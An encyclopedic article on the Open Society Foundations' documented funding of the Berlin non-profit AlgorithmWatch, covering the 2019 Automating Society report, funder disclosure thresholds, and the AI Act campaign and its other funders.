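# Open Society Foundations funding of AlgorithmWatch

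## The two organisations and the public record of the grants

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies how companies and public authorities in Europe use software to make decisions about people. It also campaigns for rules on such software, including the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Open Society Foundations (OSF), a grant-making network founded by the financier George Soros, have been among its funders.

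Two documents establish that OSF gave AlgorithmWatch money. In a press release for AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report *Automating Society*, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung credited OSF with a grant towards the work. Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation that supports AlgorithmWatch, lists OSF as a co-funder in its website profile of the organisation. Neither document gives an amount. The other public records mainly help to work out when OSF could have made a grant without being named, and how large that grant could have been.

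### AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch works on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, prepare or recommend decisions about people, whether or not the software counts as AI. Examples include credit scoring and programs that sort job applications or visa requests. AlgorithmWatch's lobby register entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH* (2026), similarly describes its field as socially relevant processes that predict or predetermine human decisions, or that make decisions automatically. Because ADM is a broader term than AI, a grant for research on ADM is not necessarily for work on AI law.

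AlgorithmWatch has been a gGmbH, a German non-profit limited company, since 2017. Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist and its only managing director, owns half the shares, and Christina Elmer and Angela Müller own a quarter each. Müller took over Lorenz Matzat's stake in February 2024, according to that year's audit report, *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2024* (Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung, 2025). An unpaid supervisory board of three, including the former federal minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, oversees the management. In June 2026 the organisation had 26 employees and interns.

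AlgorithmWatch's income rose from €1.21 million in 2022 to €1.81 million in 2023, according to Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Jahresabschluss zum 31.12.2023* (2024). It reached €2,054,196 in 2024 and fell to €2,010,861 in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) lists €1,928,193 in grants, or 96 per cent of income, along with €35,379 in donations and about €2,400 in fees for lectures and studies. The notes to that statement and the 2023 accounts both describe the funders only as foundations and other non-profit organisations in Germany and abroad, so the audited figures do not show which organisations gave the grants.

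These grants come in two main kinds, project grants and core funding. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, such as a report. AlgorithmWatch (2017) announced that Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Hans Böckler Foundation had together given a mid-six-digit sum for work on the transparency of automated decision-making (ADM) and on its use in personnel management. Core funding pays for an organisation's running and development, and the organisation decides how to spend it within its mission. When AlgorithmWatch (2020) announced three years of core funding from the Schöpflin Stiftung, it planned to spend the money on its fundraising strategy and on sharpening its advocacy positions. Core funding can therefore support a political campaign that the funder never specified, so the kind of grant affects what a funder can fairly be linked to.

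AlgorithmWatch has generally relied on project funding. In the 2024 report, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung describes it as financed mostly by project-related grants, but adds that it raised substantial sums that year to build and maintain the organisation itself, which let it pay staff beyond the life of single projects.

### The Open Society Foundations

OSF is a network of legal entities, among them the Foundation to Promote Open Society and the Open Society Institute. A grant that a recipient credits to "the Open Society Foundations" comes from one of these entities, and anyone looking for the payment in official filings has to know which one. OSF's 2019 fact sheet *Open Society in Germany* gives the network's worldwide budget for that year as $1.1 billion and describes OSF as the largest private funder of groups working for human rights, justice and democracy.

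The network opened a regional headquarters in Berlin in 2018, after moving its operations out of Budapest because of what it called an increasingly repressive political atmosphere in Hungary. About 150 people worked there in 2019. The German company behind the office also has an entry in the lobby register. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags OSF Services Berlin GmbH* (2023) covers the company's own lobbying costs and the money it receives, but has no section for grants to others, so it would not show grants to AlgorithmWatch.

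OSF budgeted $1.3 million for Germany in 2019 and gave grants to 33 German organisations in 2018. The fact sheet lists about a dozen of them as examples, including the civil rights litigators Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte but not AlgorithmWatch. This is weak evidence either way, since most of the 33 are not listed. Dividing the budget by the number of organisations, which gives roughly $39,000, is not a reliable way to estimate AlgorithmWatch's grant, because the two figures are from different years and the fact sheet does not establish that every OSF grant to a German organisation came out of the German budget.

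OSF was interested in algorithmic decision-making before the company AlgorithmWatch existed. Open Society Foundations' *Preserving Open Society in a World Run by Algorithms* recounts that in February 2015 OSF joined the Ford Foundation and the Media Democracy Fund in a call for proposals on the implications of algorithmic decision-making. The three funders were looking for researchers, investigative journalists and others outside North America. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that reports on the subject, fits that description well, but this is not evidence that its money came from the call.

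### The two documented traces

The press release contains the stronger of the two credits. In it, Bertelsmann Stiftung stated that research for the report and its publication were "supported in part by a grant" from OSF. This shows that OSF made a project grant for the report and was one of several funders. The grant's amount, its term and the entity that paid it are unknown. The year is also uncertain, because the report came out in 2019 but a grant that paid for the research probably began earlier.

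The co-funder list is harder to date because Schöpflin Stiftung gives no years or amounts for the ten names on it. The profile puts the foundation's own contribution at €215,000 a year, which matches a €645,000 grant that ran from January 2023 to December 2025, so at least that line probably dates from 2023 or later. This doesn't show that OSF was still funding AlgorithmWatch then. The list also names Bertelsmann Stiftung, a funder since 2017, and the European AI Fund under a former name. It seems to include both past and present supporters, and the OSF entry may refer to the grant that paid for part of the 2019 report.

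| Detail | Grant for *Automating Society* (2019) | Entry in the Schöpflin Stiftung's list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research and publication of the report | Not given |
| Year | Not given; report published in 2019 | Not given |
| Amount | Not given | Not given |
| Term | Not given | Not given |
| Paying entity | Not given, only "Open Society Foundations" | Not given, only "Open Society Foundations" |

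OSF normally records the kind of details missing here. DevelopmentAid's *Europe and Central Asia* (2025), an aggregator's copy of one OSF grant record, shows the usual fields of purpose, term, region, funding entity and amount. That two-year grant gave $220,000 to a grantee in the Netherlands for digital rights work. OSF publishes such records in its grants database, and private foundations in the United States must also list their grants, with recipient and amount, in a yearly tax return, Form 990-PF. The natural places to look for the payment for the 2019 report are the 2017 to 2019 returns of OSF's American entities and AlgorithmWatch's annual reports from the same period.

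Some grantees publish the amount they receive from OSF themselves. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works reported €256,337.89 in OSF income for 2022. *Financial Transparency (2019)*, from the Berlin think tank SNV, lists all of SNV's donors with their amounts and shares of the budget. OSF was among the five largest that year, funding work on digital rights and disinformation. OSF funding therefore does not in itself require European recipients to keep the amount private.

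### What the thresholds leave out

AlgorithmWatch follows a looser standard, the Initiative Transparente Zivilgesellschaft of Transparency International Germany. Under this voluntary code, a non-profit names each legal entity that provides more than 10 per cent of its annual budget. It need not disclose amounts or name funders below that threshold.

For 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists four funders above the threshold of €201,086, a tenth of €2,010,861: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the federal ministry for education and family affairs. A foundation that gave €200,000 could have stayed off the list. The lobby register also gives amounts, in bands of €10,000.

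| Funder in 2025 | Amount in the lobby register | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ministry for education and family affairs | €420,001–430,000 | about 21% |
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | €270,001–280,000 | 13–14% |
| Schöpflin Stiftung | €270,001–280,000 | 13–14% |
| Stiftung Mercator | €230,001–240,000 | 11–12% |

Together these four gave between €1.19 million and €1.23 million. If the bands match the amounts in the accounts, about €700,000 to €740,000 of AlgorithmWatch's grant income in 2025 came from funders that the rule does not require it to name. There must have been at least four of them, since none can have given more than €201,086.

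The test also applies to the money for a single year, not to the size of the whole grant. The Schöpflin Stiftung's grant, for example, averaged €215,000 a year, but €278,992 was still outstanding at the end of 2024, and the register's band for 2025 is consistent with that remainder. A three-year grant of €570,000, spent evenly, would come to €190,000 a year and stay below the threshold each year. But the threshold was lower when AlgorithmWatch was smaller. It would have been about €121,000 based on 2022 income, and an OSF grant of a given size was more likely to exceed it in the early years.

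The Lobbyregister lists private donors only if they give more than both €10,000 and a tenth of all donations. AlgorithmWatch reported total donations of between €1,920,001 and €1,930,000 for 2025, which puts the cut-off at about €192,000. This figure is uncertain because the reported total matches the line for all grants in the accounts, which must include the ministry's grant, as no other line is large enough. Without that grant, the total would be about €1.5 million and the cut-off about €150,000.

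Earlier entries are even less informative. For 2022, AlgorithmWatch reported no gifts above €20,000, the threshold in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH* (2023). Its accounts for the same year show €1,118,778 in grants. The two federal grants it reported explain at most €380,000 of this, which leaves at least €738,000 from other sources. Stiftung Mercator's grant, for example, had started that January. The form's heading was then "gifts from third parties", and AlgorithmWatch may not have counted foundation grants as gifts. The heading now also covers other donations, and the foundations appear under it. The absence of reported gifts for 2022 is therefore not evidence that OSF gave nothing that year.

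### The list of commitments at the end of 2024

One document that includes grants below the thresholds is a list of twelve grant commitments, which AlgorithmWatch supplied and Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung attached to their report on the 2024 accounts. For each commitment, it gives the funder, the project, the start and end dates, the total and the balance still open on 31 December 2024.

| Funder | Term | Total |
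|---|---|---|
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | Dec 2022–Dec 2026 | €1,499,288 |
| Stiftung Mercator | Jan 2022–Jun 2026 | €1,200,982 |
| Schöpflin Stiftung | Jan 2023–Dec 2025 | €645,000 |
| Federal family ministry | Jan 2025–Dec 2025 | €424,896 |
| Luminate | Dec 2023–Dec 2025 | €272,604 |
| Deutsche Postcode Lotterie | Sep 2024–Aug 2026 | €250,000 |
| Federal environment ministry | Jan 2025–Jun 2026 | €249,781 |
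| European AI & Society Fund | Jul 2024–Dec 2025 | €165,607 |
| Volkswagenstiftung | May 2024–Jun 2025 | €105,300 |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | Dec 2024–May 2026 | €104,000 |
| Zeit Stiftung | Jan 2024–Jan 2026 | €40,000 |
| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Jan 2023–Dec 2025 | €27,514 |

The commitments add up to about €4.98 million, and none is from OSF. The smallest entry is under €28,000, so an OSF grant is unlikely to have been left out because of its size. If the list is complete, AlgorithmWatch had no direct OSF grant running at the end of 2024, and any OSF money in 2025 would have needed a new commitment that year.

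The list is less useful for earlier years. The earliest expiry date on it is June 2025, so it seems to cover only grants that were still open. Some of the titles suggest earlier grants that are no longer listed: the lottery's money is for a second fellowship, the Robert Bosch Stiftung's is for a second round of a border technology project, and the European AI & Society Fund's is for a renewal. A project grant for a report published in 2019 would no longer appear, and neither would an OSF grant that ended in, say, 2023.

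The auditors also marked the list as an unaudited document from their client. They did make the completeness of grant income a focus of the audit, which gives some assurance about the total but not about the names. The list shows only the organisations that paid AlgorithmWatch directly, so it cannot establish where all the money originated. For example, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which contributed the smallest sum (€27,514), is one of the German groups that OSF has supported, though no document ties OSF money to that contribution. The annexes to the 2025 audit report by Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung (2026) no longer include a list of commitments, so there is no later version to compare.

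### OSF's reorganisation from 2023

In 2023, during the period in which its name is missing, OSF announced a restructuring in which it would lay off up to 40 per cent of its employees and close several satellite offices. Si (2024), in *A look into Open Society Foundations grantmaking*, put its worldwide grants over the preceding five years at $3.8 billion, with a peak of $1.2 billion in 2019, not counting $1.5 billion for recipients solely in the United States. OSF expected to fund more flexibly after the restructuring, but it was unclear whether it would give more overall.

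No source connects the restructuring with the lack of an OSF entry in the 2024 list. A simpler possible explanation is that project grants end when the project does, and the only OSF grant with a documented purpose paid for a report that appeared four years before the restructuring. OSF's support for digital rights in Europe also did not stop at once. The Dutch grant in DevelopmentAid's copy started in 2023 and ran until 2025.

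## The research grant and the "Automating Society" reports

The only OSF grant with a documented purpose paid for part of *Automating Society*, a survey of automated decision-making (ADM) in the European Union. AlgorithmWatch published the report with Bertelsmann Stiftung in January 2019. *Automating Society* covers more than 60 uses of ADM in twelve member states and contains ten recommendations, mostly for governments and EU institutions. A larger edition followed in October 2020 and does not credit OSF.

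### Who produced the 2019 report

The imprint of *Automating Society* (2019) lists AlgorithmWatch as the sole publisher and OSF only as a funder. Matthias Spielkamp edited the report. Brigitte Alfter, a Danish-German journalist who specialises in cross-border projects, coordinated the researchers and wrote the chapter on Denmark. Sarah Fischer and Ralph Müller-Eiselt made up the Bertelsmann Stiftung team, and Müller-Eiselt co-signed the introduction.

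According to the introduction, AlgorithmWatch approached Becky Hogge of OSF's information programme with the idea for the report, and Hogge "saw the application through in almost no time". This account makes it less likely that the money came from a call for proposals like the one OSF had joined in 2015. OSF probably approved the grant in 2018, given the quick application, the editorial deadline of 30 November 2018 and the roughly five days each contributor had for research.

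Neither the imprint nor *When Machines Decide*, Bertelsmann Stiftung's page on the report, explains how the funders divided the cost. Bertelsmann Stiftung supplied staff and may also have supplied money. OSF could have paid for anything from a small part of the budget to most of it.

### Method and limits

AlgorithmWatch wanted to correct a debate that relied heavily on American examples, such as software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It also wanted to give Brussels policy makers research in one language on countries whose documents they often could not read. It therefore recruited journalists, academics and lawyers who knew the countries and their languages.

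The report has a chapter on the EU and one each on Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. The researchers had four questions for each country:

- How do politicians and civil society discuss ADM?
- What rules exist or are under discussion, including codes of conduct and technical standards?
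- Which bodies oversee the systems?
- Which systems are already in use?

The answers differed widely. Bertelsmann Stiftung noted that public bodies or companies in Poland, Slovenia and Italy used automated decision-making, but politicians hardly discussed it. France had a law requiring the government to make its algorithms transparent, but no branch of government complied.

AlgorithmWatch called the report an explorative study and acknowledged its limits. With five days each, contributors could not do investigative work, file freedom of information requests or press companies that refused to answer. They relied largely on published documents, press coverage and what organisations chose to tell them. They also picked their cases instead of drawing a sample, and usually included an example when unsure whether it counted as ADM. The total of 60 therefore does not measure how common ADM was,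 and the report cannot establish what share of systems did harm.

AlgorithmWatch also applied one of its selection rules loosely. It intended to limit the report to companies from member states, but the Danish chapter covers a police system from the American company Palantir and hospital tests of IBM's Watson.

### The Finnish e-mail analysis

The report opens with a Finnish start-up, Digital Minds, which offered employers personality assessments of job applicants. Applicants logged in with a Google or Microsoft account, and software analysed their e-mails and their activity on Twitter and Facebook. Among other things, it measured how active they were online and how quickly they reacted to e-mails. The employer received a profile much like the result of a conventional personality test, showing, for example, whether the applicant was an introvert or paid attention to detail. The company stressed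 that it only automated the assessment and left the hiring decision to the employer.

Minna Ruckenstein and Julia Velkova, who wrote the Finnish chapter, doubted that applicants were free to refuse. Finnish law required their consent, but someone who needs a job may not want to refuse a prospective employer's request. The company replied that no candidate had objected so far. It said it had between 10 and 20 key clients, all of them companies.

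That figure was wrong. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Controversial service that ranked job seekers based on personal emails folds*, the Finnish broadcaster YLE found in May 2019 that fewer than ten job seekers had used the service. Juho Toivola, a co-founder, said that the e-mail analysis had been a proof of concept and that the founders' dozens of clients had bought conventional assessments. The absence of objections means little with so few users. The error also shows that five days of research could miss a company's exaggerations about its business.

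Digital Minds ended the service shortly after YLE's broadcast. AlgorithmWatch credits reports "by AlgorithmWatch and others", and the timing suggests that they probably contributed. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who had helped edit the report, took the case to Finland's data protection ombudsman in late 2018. The ombudsman, Reijo Aarnio, told YLE that the analysis probably violated the law on privacy at work and questioned whether the applicants' consent was valid. AlgorithmWatch does not mention a formal ruling, so the company seems to have stopped under public and legal pressure before there was one. The complaint and the broadcast probably mattered more than the chapter, but AlgorithmWatch learned of the service through the research that OSF helped pay for.

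### The Danish attempt to find neglected children

The Danish case was a public project in Gladsaxe, a municipality on the outskirts of Copenhagen, that aimed to identify children at risk of neglect before they showed symptoms. Gladsaxe and two other municipalities asked for an exemption from data protection rules so they could combine records from different departments.

The model gave families points for risk indicators: 3,000 for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Divorce also counted. The model was meant to produce a list of families at risk. *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder's study of all four Danish attempts to build such models, reports that a caseworker would then contact the families and offer help that they could decline. The municipality considered the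 design ethical because staff would see only the families that the algorithm picked out. But the software would still have had to process the data of many other families, which critics called surveillance.

Accounts differ on how far the project got. In the 2019 report, AlgorithmWatch wrote that the risk estimation "was then rolled out to all families with children". Ratner and Schrøder found that the project ended before the municipality could fully develop the model, and that none of the four Danish models was fully implemented. Their account is more reliable on this point because they interviewed the people in charge and read internal documents. AlgorithmWatch later wrote that the municipalities had not been allowed to roll out the system.

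The sources also give two explanations of why the project ended. According to Ratner and Schrøder, the ministry refused the exemption because it liked the idea and preferred to change the law for every municipality. In March 2018 the government made the model part of its plan against so-called ghettos, which caused a public outcry. Several parties withdrew their support, and Gladsaxe got neither an exemption nor a new law. AlgorithmWatch's *Denmark*, a chapter of the 2020 edition, adds that the municipality kept working on the algorithm in late 2018 and stopped in 2019, after data protection authorities had denied permission and the press had criticised the project. The two accounts may describe different stages of the project's failure.

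The newspaper *Politiken* broke the story in early 2018, and by December a politician from the governing coalition had told the paper that the national proposal was shelved, so the 2019 report can't have caused the political reversal. AlgorithmWatch contributed by making the case available in English.

### Why automated decisions and not only AI

The report's main conceptual argument was that "artificial intelligence" is a poor name for what policy should address. AlgorithmWatch considered the term vague and thought it suggested that machines have intentions. Most definitions of AI also exclude simple rule-based systems like Gladsaxe's table of points, even though such systems can have a large effect on people's lives.

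The Finnish chapter describes a 2015 case in which the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man a loan for building materials. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income. An outside scoring service had rated him by factors such as his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Neither the refusal nor the ruling depended on whether the scoring method counted as AI.

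AlgorithmWatch defined an ADM system as the decision-making model, the code, the data, and the political and economic circumstances of its use. The report applies this definition to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The relevant questions then include whether SyRI's data were legal, whether its model was biased, and why the government wanted it. A technical audit would not explain the government's motive, which might have been, for example, a shortage of caseworkers or a wish to push poor people into low-paid jobs.

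The definition is so broad that it has no clear boundary. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that contributors spent much of their discussion on whether particular examples belonged in the report. Borderline cases are a bigger problem for legislators, who have to decide which systems a law covers, than for researchers. The argument is strongest as a warning that a law limited to AI could miss systems that do the same work with simpler methods.

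### The recommendations and the launch

Several of the ten recommendations follow from this argument. AlgorithmWatch urged policy makers to focus on systems that predict or judge human behaviour and to leave aside speculation about superintelligence, which it called a distraction. It wanted public administrations to gain enough expertise to supervise the systems they buy, and member states to check whether their oversight bodies could examine the underlying models.

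AlgorithmWatch's most specific legal point was that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is too limited in reach. The article restricts certain fully automated decisions about individuals. But predictive policing, for instance, can send more and more patrols into a neighbourhood without using personal data, and then the GDPR does not apply. Anti-discrimination law does not help either if no particular individual suffers discrimination. The report called for a discussion of new rules for such collective effects but did not draft any.

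AlgorithmWatch also recommended that grant-making organisations earmark part of their budgets for ADM, because it found little civil society expertise on the subject, even in some large member states. The finding may well be right, but AlgorithmWatch works in this field and depends on grants, so it stood to benefit from the recommendation.

AlgorithmWatch presented the report in the European Parliament in Brussels on 29 January 2019. *Automating Society 2019* (2019) lists three members from different political groups as hosts: Liisa Jaakonsaari of the Social Democrats, Julia Reda of the Greens and Michał Boni of the centre-right European People's Party. Members of the Parliament commented on the results, and a discussion among experts followed. AlgorithmWatch also presented the report at Privacy Camp and the CPDP conference.

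The launch let AlgorithmWatch reach legislators more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In the report's introduction, AlgorithmWatch thanked OSF for making it possible to contribute "at a decisive stage of the debate". So the grant paid for research that AlgorithmWatch intended for policy makers from the start, which is different from paying for a campaign on a particular law.

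### The 2020 edition

The second edition added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland and focused on the public sector. In *Automating Society 2020*, Chiusi (2020) told a conference of journalists that more than 40 people had worked on the edition. Each country chapter combined a reported story with a research section, and comics illustrated some of the cases.

| | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
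|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 12 countries and the EU | 16 countries and the EU |
| Cases | More than 60 | More than 100 |
| Publisher | AlgorithmWatch | AlgorithmWatch and Bertelsmann Stiftung |
| Outside funder credited | OSF | None in the main edition |

There is no basis for attributing the second edition, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), to OSF money. Its imprint and its closing page on the organisations behind the report name only AlgorithmWatch and Bertelsmann Stiftung. The imprint of the German edition, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2021), does not mention OSF either. The Swiss version, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), credits an outside funder, Engagement Migros, so the publishers had not stopped naming funders altogether.

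The publishers concluded that the use of ADM had vastly increased and that most uses put people at risk. AlgorithmWatch's press release, *Vast increase of Automated Decision-Making and AI-Based Systems in Europe* (2020), cited more than 100 examples. But the number of cases per country rose only from about five to a little over six, and the researchers had again chosen the cases themselves. The spread of face recognition, which hardly appeared in the first edition, is better evidence of change than the totals. The researchers also looked for benefits but found few convincing ones, among them a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence and a Portuguese one that reportedly cut prescription fraud by 80 per cent in a year.

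AlgorithmWatch's demands had become much more concrete. It now wanted EU legislation to require public registers of the ADM systems that authorities use, listing each system's purpose, logic and developer. It also called for binding rules on data access for public interest research, and for a ban on public uses of face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance. The 2019 recommendations include none of these. AlgorithmWatch's most specific legal proposals in the two reports therefore appeared in the edition that OSF is not known to have funded.

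The first grant may still have affected the second edition. One aim in 2019 was to start a network of researchers, and AlgorithmWatch's project page, *Automating Society Report*, lists widening that network among the goals for 2020, along with developing "advocacy and policy positions" on ADM in the EU. OSF had helped pay for the groundwork, though it is impossible to tell how much of the later edition depended on it.

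### A similar grant in Britain

OSF funded comparable research elsewhere. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, applied to OSF's "Information and Digital Rights Programme" for money to investigate hidden algorithms in the welfare system. The investigation led to a report called *Poverty Panopticon*. Big Brother Watch's *Open Society Foundation Funding* states that many of the government's tools were unjustified and that several should stop immediately. It gives neither the amount nor the year of the grant.

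Both grantees applied for money to find out which systems were in use, then published the findings. Big Brother Watch linked its research more closely to action, as it planned to continue its campaign and go to court over the same systems. It says that funders cannot set its policies or direct its work, and that it would refuse money from any that tried. This is the group's own assurance, but it fits with AlgorithmWatch's account that it brought the idea for *Automating Society* to OSF.

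### Citation and influence

Other organisations have cited the 2019 report. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, drew on it to describe Digital Minds and the Gladsaxe model, but its account of the Gladsaxe model differs from the source. According to the foundation, the Danish system would have put vulnerable children into state custody pre-emptively. The AlgorithmWatch chapter it cites describes a system for tracing children with special needs, and the municipality planned to offer their families voluntary help.

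AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2020* (2020) records that officials heard about the second edition's findings at an online launch with representatives of the European Commission and Parliament, including the Finnish member Miapetra Kumpula-Natri. Their attendance does not show that anyone changed a position, and neither launch announcement mentions a decision that followed from the reports. The clearest practical consequence is still the end of the Finnish e-mail service.

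## The AI Act campaign and who paid for it

AlgorithmWatch campaigned on the AI Act from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 until the EU adopted the law in 2024, and then turned to how Germany would apply it. The largest known grant expressly for its policy and advocacy work came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. OSF money reached the campaign indirectly, through the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations and makes grants under its own name.

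### What AlgorithmWatch asked for

In November 2021, AlgorithmWatch helped write a joint civil society statement on the proposed AI Act, and 123 organisations signed it. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report December 2021* (2023), the statement became the foundation of AlgorithmWatch's advocacy, and AlgorithmWatch was for a long time the only NGO in Germany that focused on the Act.

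By September 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were negotiating the final text. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International wrote to the two German ministers in charge, Marco Buschmann (justice) and Robert Habeck (economy). Their open letter, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International's *Gewährleisten Sie den Schutz der Menschen und Menschenrechte* (2023), contains five demands:

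- Organisations that use high-risk AI systems should assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and publish the assessment.
- An EU database should list high-risk systems and their use, with no exceptions for police and migration authorities.
- The law should rule out biometric recognition, such as face recognition, in publicly accessible spaces, both live and afterwards on recordings.
- National security should not be a blanket exemption.
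- The Commission's definition of high-risk AI should stay as it was, without an added clause that would let providers avoid the rules.

AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty argued that the proposed exceptions to registration covered exactly the areas where people are most vulnerable. They also warned that the national security exemption would invite abuse because Europe has no common definition of the term. They reminded the ministers of a promise on face recognition in the German government's coalition agreement.

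A longer statement with 150 signatures accompanied the letter. It also called for bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing, and for a right to complain to a national authority. AlgorithmWatch was one of the statement's thirteen drafters. The passage on registration links to AlgorithmWatch's April 2022 issue paper, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch did much of the work on that demand.

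### What the law contains

The adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives AlgorithmWatch part of what it wanted on impact assessments and registration, and very little on the other points.

| Demand | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No such duty | Article 27: a duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
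| Public register | Providers register high-risk systems; users do not | Articles 49 and 71: public authorities also register their use, but police, migration and border entries go into a non-public section |
| No biometric identification in public spaces | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Article 5: a similar ban with exceptions. Article 26: police may search recordings with authorisation |
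| No broad national security exemption | Exemption only for exclusively military systems | Article 2: exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| No extra clause in the high-risk definition | Every use on a list counts as high-risk | Article 6: providers may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people |

The impact assessment is the clearest gain, because the Commission had not proposed one, but it is narrower than the campaign demanded. Most private companies don't have to do one, and those that do must notify an authority of the results but need not publish the full assessment. The final law also gives people the right to complain to a national authority, which the draft lacked.

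AlgorithmWatch opposed changes to the Commission's draft on national security and the high-risk definition. It lost on both points, so the adopted law is further from its position than the draft was.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) credits the fund's grantees with "significant victories", including the impact assessments and partial bans on several uses of AI. It also quotes European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that helped coordinate the campaign, as saying that none of the achievements would exist without the civil society coalition. The fund and EDRi both have an interest in this account, since the fund was reporting on its own spending and EDRi was a grantee. The Parliament adopted many of the coalition's demands in its negotiating position, which makes some influence plausible. But the coalition acted together, so AlgorithmWatch's own effect is hard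 to isolate.

### The law's timetable and the German rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most of the high-risk rules, including the impact assessments, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed dropping the duty to register systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk category. The 2024 dates are therefore not a reliable guide to which high-risk duties apply in December 2026.

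Germany needs its own law to decide, among other things, which authorities supervise AI. The federal digital ministry's draft dates from 11 September 2025. AlgorithmWatch sent the ministry an eleven-page submission on 10 October, after sending two papers to members of the Bundestag in March and May 2024. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) summarises AlgorithmWatch's two main requests as a supervisory authority that people can reach easily and a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

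AlgorithmWatch has also been asking the German legislature for much of what it did not get from the EU. It has proposed a national register of AI used by public bodies, with their risk assessments and the names of the people responsible. In September 2024 it opposed new biometric powers for the federal police and criminal investigators.

### Stiftung Mercator's grant and the lobbying costs

Stiftung Mercator committed €1,200,982 for January 2022 to June 2026, an average of about €267,000 a year. AlgorithmWatch's *From evidence to impact* announced the grant for an initial three years and said the foundation would support the group's "policy and advocacy work" and help it build a sustainable organisation. The list of commitments attached to the audit report by Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung shows €469,504 still open at the end of 2024, so about €731,000 belongs to the first three years,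 which include most of the AI Act negotiations.

For 2025, AlgorithmWatch declared lobbying costs of between €30,001 and €40,000 and 0.51 full-time lobbying posts. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) gives the same figures for 2024. The declared costs are much lower than the organisation's funding, as Stiftung Mercator alone gave it more than €230,000 in 2025.

This gap is not evidence of under-reporting. The German register covers contact with the Bundestag and the federal government, including about EU laws, but not lobbying in Brussels. Policy and advocacy work also includes research, publications and coordination with other groups, much of which may not count as lobbying. The declared costs are therefore a poor measure of what the AI Act campaign cost.

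### The pooled fund's grants to AlgorithmWatch

The European AI & Society Fund started in 2020 as the European AI Fund. Its *Annual Report August 2020* describes its first open call as "targeted core funding" to strengthen organisations' capacity for policy and advocacy. AlgorithmWatch received €130,000 to develop proposals for laws and voluntary standards, run campaigns and build coalitions, with a focus on the workplace and the public sector. The grant falls between project and core funding because it supported a whole area of work rather than a single report.

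The grant began in April 2021, the month of the Commission's proposal, and the fund extended it until June 2024.

| Grant | Term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research on ADM in the pandemic | From January 2021 | €44,825 |
| Policy and advocacy, as first awarded | April 2021–October 2022 | €130,000 |
| The same grant after a first extension | April 2021–April 2023 | €173,333 |
| The same grant after further extension | April 2021–June 2024 | €293,338 |
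| Renewal | July 2024–December 2025 | €165,607 |

The three totals for policy and advocacy are cumulative. The first extension increased both the funding and its duration by a third, so AlgorithmWatch continued to receive money at the same rate. By the end of 2023, only the British charity Glitch had a larger total on the fund's list.

The €293,338 grant matters most for the AI Act because its term covers nearly all of the legislative process. It comes to about €90,000 a year, which is a third of Stiftung Mercator's average annual funding and roughly 7 per cent of AlgorithmWatch's 2022 income. It was probably most important in 2021, before the Mercator grant began, although AlgorithmWatch also had core funding from the Schöpflin Stiftung then.

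The renewal came too late to affect the text of the law. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*, AlgorithmWatch planned to advocate for effective enforcement of the AI Act and test ways to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It also planned more journalism questioning the hype about AI.

### Who pays in and who chooses

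Thirteen foundations supported the fund at the end of 2023, including OSF, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla and Luminate. The Network of European Foundations in Brussels hosts it. Each donor has a seat on the steering committee, which sets the strategy and approves the budget. Donors can also join the groups that select grantees.

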